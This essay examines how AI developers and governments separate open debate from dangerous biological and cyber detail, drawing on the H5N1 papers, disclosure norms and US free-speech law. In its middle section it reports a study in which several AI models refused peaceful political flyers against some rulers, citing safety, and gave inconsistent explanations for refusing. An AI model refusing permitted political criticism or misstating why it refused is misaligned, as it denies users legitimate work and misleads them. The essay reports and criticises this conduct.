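# Discussing biological and cyber misuse of AI: how developers and governments separate open debate from dangerous detail

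## Dual-use knowledge and two older disputes about publishing it

Dual-use knowledge can serve both beneficial work and serious harm. Much of biology and computer security is dual-use, and AI models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series now help people with both subjects. The same explanation of how a virus grows can help a vaccine maker or, in some cases, someone planning an attack. Companies that build the models, outside researchers who test them and governments that regulate them therefore have to decide what anyone may discuss openly and which details to withhold. Biologists and security researchers had to make that decision about their own publications years earlier, and their disputes produced many of the options that AI developers use today.

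### Basic terms

Two harmless and now routine jobs illustrate dual-use knowledge because they call for skills that an attacker would also want. A vaccine maker grows large amounts of a weakened pathogen to produce a live vaccine. A network administrator tries to break into the company's own network to find weak points before anyone else does. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema recommended the second practice in a 1993 paper, which was controversial according to *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*, a flyingpenguin blog post on the history of the subject.

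The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *information hazard*. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, quote his definition of it as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The word "true" separates these hazards from misinformation. A method for making a weakened vaccine virus dangerous again would be an information hazard, as would a list of the unfixed holes in a particular hospital's network. The fact that vaccine makers grow weakened viruses is hardly a hazard, and general advice to test one's network is harmless. Since almost any fact could conceivably help someone do harm, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, reserve a narrower term, "information hazard of concern", for information that someone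 could use to cause broad and significant harm with little or no modification.

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with a model than with the sources they already have, such as web search. A vaccine technician who asks a model for something in the standard textbook gets almost no uplift, but an administrator who has never tested a network may get a lot.

A *classifier* is a small, separate AI system that reads requests or answers and flags those that fall under a rule. Ideally it stops the attacker but not the technician or the administrator, though all three may type much the same question. An *open-weight model* has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. The administrator can run one on a private machine without sending network details to an outside company, and a vaccine laboratory can adapt one to its own data. Anyone else can run it too, without the developer's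 classifier. A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. It might include how often the model wrongly refused ordinary questions about vaccine production or network testing.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them. By 2012, about 60% of the people with known infections had died. Holtcamp (2012) notes in *One Study, Two Paths* that scientists dispute this figure because it leaves out infected people who never saw a doctor. Scientists did not know whether the virus could ever become transmissible between mammals.

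In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had produced a form of H5N1 that was contagious among ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. The U.S. National Institutes of Health had funded the work. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

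The U.S. government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both manuscripts. The board had no legal power over publication. In December 2011 all 23 members, by Holtcamp's account, voted to recommend that the journals print the general result but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Board members defended the vote in a January 2012 article, which the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints along with the official statements. They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and compared their position to that of nuclear physicists in the 1940s. The journals and the researchers agreed, but *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a written plan for getting the missing parts to responsible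 scientists who needed them.

That plan never came. On 20 January 2012 the researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which eventually lasted about a year. In mid-February the World Health Organization brought 22 participants to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions under tight security and concluded that redaction was "not viable". Nobody had a workable way to decide which laboratories should receive the details, or to keep the details confidential after sharing them. Some participants added that a competent virologist could work out the removed details because the methods were standard. The group preferred full publication after a delay to explain the research to the public and review its safety.

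The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, new data and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote for publishing Fouchier's after some clarifications. The majority now thought that the papers did not describe a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne, and that the data might help health agencies watch for dangerous strains. It also worried that withholding the data would damage cooperation with countries where the virus circulates. The six dissenters read the Fouchier data as "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of them soon.

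Ken Berns, a board member, explained the reversal more bluntly to Holtcamp. There was no good international mechanism for passing on the details, he said, and no agency was willing to run one. This seems to me the more important of the two reasons, because it would have applied even to a paper the whole board considered dangerous.

Fouchier still needed an export licence from the Dutch government before he could send the final paper to *Science*. The government granted it in late April, as CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. *Science* published Fouchier's on 21 June, ending what *Bird flu study published after US terrorism debate* (Ritter, 2012) called a saga. Lewis and colleagues consider the underlying arguments largely unresolved. They also point out that when secrecy is attempted so late,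 bad actors can learn from the public fight over release which approaches experts find most dangerous.

### The research rules that followed

A finished manuscript is hard to contain, so the rules that came out of the dispute mostly apply earlier, when scientists request funding. On 29 March 2012 the White House issued a policy for federally funded research that involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and might produce any of seven effects, such as greater transmissibility. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, notes that this policy would have covered the H5N1 experiments at the proposal stage.

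In 2013 the health department added seven conditions for funding H5N1 work of this kind. The first, which Epstein considers the most important, is that the virus must be one that natural evolution could produce. Otherwise the research protects against a threat that only the research is likely to create. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at government laboratories, the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The health department lifted its pause in December 2017 and introduced a new review process, based on the properties of the pathogen an experiment would generate instead of a list of starting organisms. Surveillance and vaccine production, including making fast-growing vaccine strains, were exempt.

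The new process reviewed only four proposals in seven years. Yet in a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might generate such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or the policy missed most of the work, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring. A 2024 policy combined the separate rules. Like all the earlier policies, it covered only government-funded research.

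The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced these rules on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society, which can include an information hazard. Research that might meet the definition needs a recommendation from an independent review body before an agency may fund it. The policy only suggests that journal editors "could consider" a stricter review for such manuscripts. The ban covers purely computational work, including the design of novel agents, only if it involves a foreign entity on a government list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House will convene a group to monitor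 AI in biology but has not banned its use in hazardous projects.

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported the objection and gave mid-November as the planned start. Cobb (2026) explained in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that research the National Institutes of Health had already flagged remained on hold in the meantime.

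### Full disclosure, secrecy and the deadline

Security researchers have been arguing about publication for longer, and locksmiths argued about it before they did. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* begins with an 1853 treatise on locks by Alfred C. Hobbs, who held that honest public discussion of a lock's weaknesses leads to better locks.

In software, the position closest to Hobbs's is *full disclosure*, in which the finder of a flaw publishes all the details to everyone at once. Finders did this on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. Supporters favored the practice because vendors often failed to act on private reports. An article from USENIX, an association of computing professionals, dismissed open communication between finders and vendors as "more of a myth than anything". Publishing the flaw, sometimes with a working program that exploited it, forced the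 vendor to act. It also let administrators test and protect their own systems.

Attackers could read the same lists. Marcus Ranum, founder of an intrusion-detection software company, told the Black Hat security conference in July 2000 that full disclosure was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies" (unskilled attackers who run other people's tools). According to ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws*, Ranum wanted researchers to keep flaws secret and stop writing tools to exploit them. But secrecy restrains only the people who agree to it. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handled reports of flaws, noted in its own policy that people routinely found and published flaws before vendors had a fair chance to respond.

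CERT/CC's compromise was to tell the vendor privately and publish 45 days after the first report, in most cases whether or not a fix existed. NewsFactor Network's *Full Disclosure* describes the policy at a time when the centre expected about 3,000 newly announced flaws a year. People first called this approach "responsible disclosure", which Linux Today's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* defines as private notice to the vendor, followed by full public details when the fix is released or later. The more neutral name *coordinated disclosure* has since become common. The deadline matters because without one, a slow vendor could keep a flaw secret for years while its customers remained exposed. For the same reason, current practice also includes deadlines for flaws that AI finds.

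### Why a patch matters

A software vendor can usually fix a flaw in its product. Once the vendor has issued a patch and users have installed it, the details are of little use to attackers and the finder can publish them. The danger declines slowly because some users install the patch late, but secrecy about the flaw can still end, and the dispute is over how many days the finder should wait before publishing.

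Most biological weaknesses have no such end date. If an experiment reveals a way for a virus to escape a vaccine, no one can distribute a fix within 45 days. A new vaccine or drug may take years, if it comes at all. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Readers worried that someone might do the same with smallpox, a related virus. Lewis and colleagues report that some experts nevertheless welcomed the paper, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and encouraged work on drugs. Such remedies are partial and slow to develop, and no one can work on them without knowing about the weakness.

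In 2013 researchers described what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. Their journal let them withhold its genetic sequence until someone had developed an antitoxin. Lewis and colleagues explain that this also kept the sequence from most of the groups that could have developed one. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterial strains, their results contradicted the original findings, and an existing antitoxin worked. Secrecy hinders medical countermeasures more than software fixes, because a vendor can repair its own code in private while countermeasures depend on many separate laboratories.

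### From journal editors to AI developers

Both disputes concerned a fixed text. A paper or security advisory is the same for every reader and offers no further help to one who gets stuck. This matters a great deal in biology, where Lewis and colleagues describe tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down, as a possibly important barrier to misuse. They also note that technical jargon can keep outsiders away. An AI model explains the jargon, answers follow-up questions and adapts to what the user already knows, and it does so for millions of people. How much of the practical barrier it removes has to be measured.

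The NSABB had two manuscripts, several months and a classified briefing to help it decide what should be revealed. An AI developer has to settle its rules before it has seen the questions, and software then applies them in seconds. But the developer has options that no journal editor had. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues list several in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, including releasing a model in stages, restricting some of its capabilities, and giving access only to screened applicants. Screened access resembles the arrangement that governments wanted but could not set up in 2012 for sharing the H5N1 details with selected laboratories. A company that runs the model on its own computers can at least check who is asking and change the rules later.

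Wasil and colleagues also stress that a developer can later release a paper or model it has withheld, but cannot take back one it has already released. Open weights are the clearest case, because every downloaded copy keeps working whatever the developer decides afterwards.

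## How misuse safeguards differ from policing opinion

The people who wanted secrecy in those disputes objected to sharing methods and tools, not to anyone's opinions. The NSABB wanted the journals to print Fouchier's conclusion but leave out the methods, and Marcus Ranum wanted researchers to stop circulating attack tools, whatever the researchers thought of software vendors. AI developers try to draw the same distinction with a *misuse safeguard*, which is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help, such as refusal training, a filter or a limit on who has access. *Content moderation*, by contrast, means removing or limiting expression because of its message, for example because it is hateful, false or offensive.

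The difference between misuse safeguards and content moderation has to lie in why content leads to a refusal. Safeguards do depend on content, since a filter for virology questions has to process what those questions say. The two also look alike to the user, because in both cases the model declines a request, and critics often suspect that safeguards are just content moderation under a politer name.

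### Five questions to ask of any restriction

No court or agency uses the following questions as a set, but together they separate the two practices fairly well.

1. Does the restriction target a usable capability or a viewpoint? Working attack code gives its reader a capability, and an essay claiming that governments exaggerate cyber threats does not. One way to check is to reverse the opinion in a request and keep everything else. If a model will write the speech for a vaccine mandate but not the speech against it, the restriction concerns viewpoint.
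2. Is the harm severe and physical? An epidemic qualifies, as does a hospital without working computers. Offence and political embarrassment do not. Computer crime fits this question less neatly than biology does, because theft and fraud can do great damage without injuring anyone.
3. Would the answer add to what is already available? This is the question of uplift, and it depends on the person asking as well as on the answer.
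4. Does debate about the risk and about policy stay open? People should still be able to discuss how likely an attack is, who caused an accident and what the law ought to be.
5. Can a legitimate user get an exemption? A vaccine laboratory can prove what it is and receive fuller answers. Bans on opinions seldom work this way, and it would be an odd government that issued permits to insult the king.

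A restriction that targets a viewpoint is policing opinion, regardless of the other answers on the list. If it targets a capability, those answers indicate how much it burdens ordinary users, and a bad answer is a reason to narrow the restriction.

### Three requests about biology

Suppose a user asks whether governments should make AI companies test, before release, whether their models could help someone start a pandemic. The model should answer, even if the user thinks the risk is invented, because an answer gives nobody the means to start a pandemic. A crude keyword filter might catch the question, but a refusal would shut down the policy debate that safeguards are supposed to leave alone.

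A student then asks why some vaccines contain a live but weakened virus. This is closer to the dangerous subject matter, but the answer is in any textbook. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that banning such material would achieve little, because criminals already know the obvious and general facts or can work them out, and would restrict a huge range of news reporting, entertainment and ordinary conversation. He makes a similar point about detailed but widely available works. If one website carrying *The Anarchist Cookbook* disappears, the criminal uses another.

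A third user wants step-by-step instructions for making a virus spread more easily, including how to correct the work when it fails. This is a request for a capability, and the possible harm is enormous. Refusing it does not prevent anyone from arguing for or against such research. It is harder to judge whether the steps would add anything. A competent virologist might work them out unaided, as with the H5N1 methods, and a refusal would do little to stop one. The refusal is meant to stop the much larger number of people who could not. A few laboratories have good reasons to ask, so the rule also needs a way to give them access.

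None of these outcomes depends on what the user believes.

### A pamphlet criticising a ruler

A protest flyer attacking a head of state gives nobody a dangerous capability, anyone can write one by hand, and a model's refusal to write one suppresses political debate directly. Misuse safeguards should not block it. Yet several leading models often refused requests for such flyers in March 2026, and they refused more often for some rulers than for others.

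The evidence comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). The Board is a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms. Its researchers put seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They compared five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that have no such laws or rarely use them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place they named four targets, such as the head of state or the government in general, and they made every request five times, which produced 13,524 usable responses. All the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address.

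| Type of request | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion on a leader or government | 41% | 41% |
| Argument for violence, or satire depicting it | 94% | 92% |

As the bottom row shows, the models refused requests involving violence almost regardless of which government was involved, which is how a rule about harm should work, though it is debatable whether a violent limerick is harmful enough to refuse. Only requests for peaceful criticism showed a gap between the permissive and restrictive places. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of these requests for the permissive places and 59% for the restrictive ones. It wrote a flyer against Donald Trump and one against King Charles III in all five attempts, but refused all five times for Xi Jinping, the King of Thailand and the Saudi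 crown prince. xAI's Grok 4 Fast never refused, so these refusals are not technically necessary.

Many of the refusals were phrased in terms of safety. Claude Opus 4.1 warned that a flyer against the Chinese government could "put individuals at risk if used in certain contexts". Google's Gemini 3 Pro said it could not produce content that broke Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy. A protester in Bangkok could indeed go to prison, but that danger comes from the state. A model that refuses for this reason helps enforce the law it warns about, in this case against a user in Australia.

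The Oversight Board could not establish why the models behaved this way. The causes might include biased training data, side effects of training a model to be cautious, deliberate restrictions or some mixture of these. The models' own explanations are unreliable, because several cited a general policy against criticising world leaders and then criticised other world leaders on request. Local law also cannot explain the refusal rate for Taiwan, which was the fifth-highest of the ten places even though Taiwan protects political speech.

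A separate study in *Nature* in May 2026 points towards the training data. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes how university researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. State-controlled text may simply make up much of the training data in some languages.

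The Board's study used only two prompts for critical material, tested the underlying models instead of the consumer apps, and covered versions that their makers have since replaced. Despite these limits, the overall gap is large, and it is hard to see what legitimate safety rule could account for it.

### Advocacy, instruction and intent in US law

The US Constitution does not stop a company from setting up its model to refuse to write such flyers, criticise the King of Thailand or discuss virology, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private developers. Constitutional questions arise when the government orders a company to block an answer or punishes someone for giving one.

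Courts then look at whether the rule singles out a subject or a side. A ban on all political flyers is *content-based* because it singles out a subject. A ban on flyers that criticise the president is also *viewpoint-based* because it singles out one side, and courts almost never uphold such rules. To survive, a content-based law must serve a compelling government interest and be narrowly tailored to it, which is a demanding standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) cites a New York law that seized criminals' earnings from their books only if the books described their crimes. New York wanted to compensate victims, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1991 because its scope did not match that purpose.

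A statute against publishing instructions for a biological weapon would also be content-based. It would apply regardless of an author's politics, which removes the worst constitutional problem, but the government would still have to justify the statute or fit it into a recognised exception.

Incitement is the best-known exception. Ohio convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, of advocating violence after he spoke at a rally there, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1969. Under the rule quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and likely to succeed. Someone may therefore write an essay arguing that a revolution would be good, and a model may help write it.

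The *Brandenburg* test is poorly suited to instructions. It requires imminence because a heated speech can make people act before anyone has time to answer it. Volokh points out that instructions appeal to people who plan ahead, and a guide to building a sophisticated bomb is just as dangerous months before the explosion as the day before. Lower courts have accordingly rejected *Brandenburg* defences from people who taught a specific crime to specific listeners. The Congressional Research Service lists cases involving tax fraud, drug manufacture and bombs for an expected riot.

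A published manual is a harder case because its author does not know who will read it. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, relatives of murder victims sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a handbook for contract killers that the murderer had bought a year earlier. The trial court considered the book repugnant but found no incitement, and the appeals court reversed that decision in 1997. RCFP, a press-freedom organisation, reports that the appeals judges focused on the publisher's alleged admission that it knew killers would use the book, and refused to protect "speech so explicit in its palpable entreaties to violent crime".

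That admission limits the case's value as a precedent. Volokh calls it unusual and notes that the publisher made it only for the purposes of a motion. Few publishers will concede that they meant to help murderers, and an AI company certainly will not. The lawsuit also took *Hit Man* off the market but failed to suppress it, because several people who did not fear liability put the text online, where it was free and easier to find than before.

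Congress took a similar approach to bomb-making. Within hours of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on teaching people to make explosives for criminal purposes, and the Senate attached it to several bills before it passed in 1999. The Justice Department had advised Congress in 1997 that the government generally may not punish people for spreading truthful information they obtained lawfully, even if using it would be dangerous. The department thought the proposal could survive a constitutional challenge if it depended on what the speaker intended or knew.

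The resulting law, section 842(p) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, covers explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons. The law makes it a crime to teach their making or use, or to distribute information about it, with the intent that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence. It also makes it a crime to give the information to someone while knowing that the person intends such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

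A company counts as a person under this law, but a developer whose model answers a stranger's question would rarely have the required intent or knowledge. Most of the answers that misuse safeguards block are therefore legal under the statute, and developers who refuse to give operational steps are mostly applying their own rule. A company might break the law if it knew that a user had announced a plan to kill people and kept answering.

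### The hydrogen bomb and the encryption program

The writer's intent did not matter in *United States v. The Progressive*. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, even though its author, Howard Morland, had used unclassified sources and wanted to challenge government secrecy. Such an order, which stops speech before it appears, is a *prior restraint*, and American courts are especially reluctant to allow one. The government abandoned the case after others published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

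Volokh doubts that the article seriously endangered anyone, since only an advanced country can build a hydrogen bomb and such a country probably has scientists who could work out the design. The most famous American case of technical censorship therefore probably involved information that added little to anyone's ability to build a bomb.

In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. An appeals court panel held in 1999 that the code was protected speech, but the ruling lost its force when the full court agreed to rehear the case. People still cite *Bernstein* for the idea that code is speech, although the case did not settle that question.

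The government's best argument in such cases is that a computer can run code without any human having understood it, so a restriction might target what the code does rather than what it expresses. Volokh leaves that argument open but observes that it could never justify restricting a description of the same method in ordinary English, which is dangerous only because a person reads it. A working attack program and a paragraph explaining how the attack works might therefore have different legal protection, even if an AI model produced both for the same user.

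### Volokh's exception for mass death

Volokh proposes replacing this patchwork with three narrow exceptions for speech that substantially helps people commit crimes. The government could restrict such speech when the speaker addresses a few people he knows are likely criminals, when the information has virtually no lawful use, such as a stolen password, or when it helps people cause extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack. Volokh is confident about the first exception but tentative about the other two.

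The exception for extraordinary harm matters most for biology. Volokh sets the threshold at roughly tens of thousands of deaths in a single incident. Below that, in this view, the First Amendment requires society to accept some risk, even a slightly higher risk of murder. Above it, the government might ban publication of certain details, even by people who have never worked for it or signed a secrecy agreement. Courts would not have to estimate the likelihood of an attack, because nobody can usefully do so.

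Volokh would base the test on the size of the harm because the alternatives could too easily be extended to other speech. If courts allow a ban on bomb-making instructions because bombs are serious, legislators will make the same argument about drug recipes. They may then extend it to ways of breaking into computers, which can cost billions in total, and eventually to tax evasion. A test of the speaker's purpose has a different problem, because it would miss a magazine like *The Progressive*, which published for political reasons, or a website that copies a manual to protest against censorship.

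A ban would still have considerable drawbacks. Volokh expects that it would suppress some valuable speech, hamper research on defences and make it harder to debate whether certain laboratory equipment should be legal. It would also require people to trust the government more than free speech law usually does. Volokh's example of the dilemma is the mousepox paper, which both exposed a threat and made it somewhat worse.

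If Volokh is right, a law that forced developers to block detailed help with a pandemic pathogen would have a fair chance in court, but a law that forced them to block help with breaking into computers would be much more doubtful, because few cyberattacks could kill tens of thousands of people and defenders use the same knowledge every day to protect networks. Companies remain free to refuse both kinds of help without a law requiring it.

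### Whether a model's answer is speech, and whose

All these cases involved human authors, but AI companies have begun to claim the same protection for what their models write. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, from July 2026, describes two lawsuits in which companies made this claim. In one, a mother blamed a Character.AI chatbot for her son's suicide. In the other, plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI's ChatGPT had helped with a mass shooting at a university. The trial judge in the Character.AI case was unconvinced that "words strung together by an LLM are speech" and let the suit proceed. The parties then settled, and the OpenAI case was still at an early stage in July, so no court has definitively decided whether model output is protected speech.

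In *AI and the First Amendment*, Corbin Barthold (2026), then a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues for First Amendment protection, starting with the reader's rights and putting the company's second. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people confirm with the post office that they wanted to receive foreign communist propaganda. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protected a man's right to possess obscene films at home. On this argument, readers and viewers have a right to receive material whatever the standing of its source. Barthold later illustrated the point at a panel in Congress, recorded by NetCaucus (2026), by saying that Aristotle has no First Amendment rights but an American has a right to read him.

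Barthold adds that companies make editorial choices when they select training data and decide which answers a model will give. Courts have protected such choices by newspapers, parade organisers and social media platforms. If a model's output had no protection, the government could dictate what it must say about immigration enforcement or slavery. Calling a chatbot a product would not justify denying it protection, since books and films are products too.

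Some scholars reject the premise that a chatbot's output is speech. The Columbia Journalism Review column relies on a 2021 article by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who described a language model as a system that stitches together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. The columnist argues that text produced this way is not speech because there is no intent to communicate behind it. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that a chatbot has rights, but it weakens Barthold's argument about readers much less, because that argument does not require the source to intend anything.

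The other two speakers on the September 2026 panel accepted part of Barthold's case. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) agreed that government control over the viewpoints people encounter is the greatest danger. But Iorio argued that many of a developer's design choices are not expressive, and that the hard part is separating these from the expressive ones so that the government can still protect people from harm. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) said the strongest interest belongs to users, who both receive information and shape it through their questions. Ruane also stressed that First Amendment rights have always had limits. Ruane expects the difficult cases to involve agents, which take actions as well as producing text, and disputes over who is liable when an answer leads to harm, since one company may build the model, another may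 deploy it and a third may supply the safety filter.

The dispute over whether AI output is speech matters less for misuse safeguards than the volume of argument suggests. If output is not speech, the government can require filters fairly freely, including political ones. Treating output as speech rules out political filters but can still allow a narrow rule on weapons details under an exception like Volokh's, which is clearly the better result. Barthold's theory also protects developers who want to block operational biology. It treats that decision as an editorial choice, so a government that tried to forbid it would have a constitutional problem.

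### Censorship in American AI politics

In 2025, American politicians extended their long-running argument about censorship on social media to AI. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, the federal office that tests advanced models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained in the announcement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet the announcement also directed CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and the office's biological and cyber testing continued.

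Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers said it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. This separates security from opinion more cleanly than the American approach does. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it tested their cyber skills and their resistance to malicious instructions, but it also counted how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Users may well want to know about such bias, as the Oversight Board's results suggest. But to measure it, a government office has to decide which political statements are misleading, which it doesn't have to do when testing whether a model can break into a server.

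On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directing agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to avoid. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, lists the order and the procurement rules that followed among several signs of federal interest in the values of AI models, and warns that regulating the documents in which developers set out those values raises First Amendment problems. The order applies only to government purchases, and the government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. But it still concerns viewpoint, unlike a test of whether a model helps with pathogens.

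Federal action moved from purchasing to regulation a year later, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) invited comments until 31 July on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that suppress accurate answers. A December 2025 executive order had directed the FTC to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models", and the FTC said Colorado was apparently coercing companies to advance the state's ideological objectives. The proposal would treat hidden ideological distortion as a deceptive business practice. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) interprets it to mean that a company that advertised its model as superior could face enforcement if the government found the model's answers insufficiently supported, although a prominent disclaimer might avoid liability.

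Supporters present the measure as a defence against censorship, but critics with quite different politics see it as censorship. The Foundation, which generally defends business, denied that officials can easily separate fact from opinion. TechFreedom (2026) complained that the draft does not explain how the First Amendment could permit such enforcement. EFF (2026), a digital rights organisation, called the proposal a viewpoint-based prior restraint that would make the commission an arbiter of accuracy, and argued that the disclaimers would make matters worse.

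In *Chilling Political Dissent*, the legal scholar Clay Calvert (2026) compared the proposal with the Oversight Board's study from the same month. Calvert considers the commission's suspicion of companies speculative, but sees the refusals the Board measured as a real problem. The comparison is fair because the Board had more than 13,000 responses that anyone could try to reproduce, and its remedy was disclosure by companies, with no official deciding which answers are true.

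### Broad filters and informal pressure

The five questions work well on clear cases but are harder to apply to a filter that covers a whole topic, such as the broad biology filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Such a filter treats critics and defenders of virus research the same, but it can still hinder debate. A journalist who wants to know whether a laboratory accident could have started an outbreak needs some virology, as does a campaigner who thinks a particular experiment should never have received funding. If the model will discuss research policy but none of the research, the debate is open only in a limited sense.

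Exemptions only partly solve this, because a developer can verify a university laboratory much more easily than a sceptical citizen with no institution, who may have the more awkward questions. A restriction in an underlying model can also reach every product that other companies build on it, although a private filter, unlike a state ban on publication, leaves libraries, journals and rival models untouched. These problems are reasons to keep such filters narrow and temporary, but they do not make a clumsy biology filter political.

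Officials who lack the power to ban something may try to get a private company to do it for them, a practice that American lawyers call *jawboning*. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it mentioned its power to recommend prosecution, police officers followed up with visits, and the distributors withdrew the titles. The Court found this unconstitutional. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Court let the gun-rights group sue a New York financial regulator who had allegedly offered insurers leniency if they dropped the group as a customer. The Court explained that officials may try to persuade but may not coerce a private party in order to punish or suppress views they dislike.

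The same distinction applies to a developer's dealings with government. If a security agency tells a company that a certain technique is dangerous and the company adjusts its filter, the agency has supplied information that the company can check. But if an official with influence over the company's contracts suggests widening the pathogen filter to cover claims that a government laboratory caused an outbreak, and the company complies, the result would be state censorship, because the filter would block an accusation against the government. This would be true even if the company described the change as a biosecurity rule and the software were identical. EFF worries that the trade commission's proposal invites this kind of censorship, since a vague rule gives companies a reason to guess what officials want.

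Users would find such pressure very hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five individuals claimed that federal officials had pushed social media platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible for the removals. An AI user is in a worse position because they have no deleted post to point to, and the explanation a model gives for a refusal may be wrong.

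Only the companies can supply the missing evidence. The Oversight Board wants them to publish government requests that affect a model's output at any stage, from training to later updates, and to tell users whether a refusal results from a law, a company policy or official pressure. Social media companies already publish counts of government removal requests. A very precise notice about a misuse safeguard could help an attacker work out exactly what the rule allows, but a company can disclose that an official asked for a change, and on which subject, without publishing the technical detail that the filter protects.

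## Judging whether a detail is too hazardous to share

A company that reports such a request must still decide which technical details to leave out of its notice. Authors, conference speakers and peer reviewers make similar decisions, often with little practice. Most of the life scientists surveyed in *Unmet Expectations* had considered the risks of releasing information less than once a year, and most had no formal instruction in considering those risks.

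The decision is easier to make in stages. Someone unsure about sharing a detail can first ask what kind of hazard it is, who could use it, and how easily those people would find it anyway. They can then find the least detailed version that still serves the purpose and compare its likely harm with its likely benefit. Because one person's judgement is unreliable here, the last step is to consult someone else and write down the reasons for the decision.

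### Data, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts these hazards partly by how the information is conveyed. A *data hazard* is specific data that creates a risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that creates a risk even without specific data. For example, a well-prepared physicist might need no guidance beyond the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea or fact, even one already in print.

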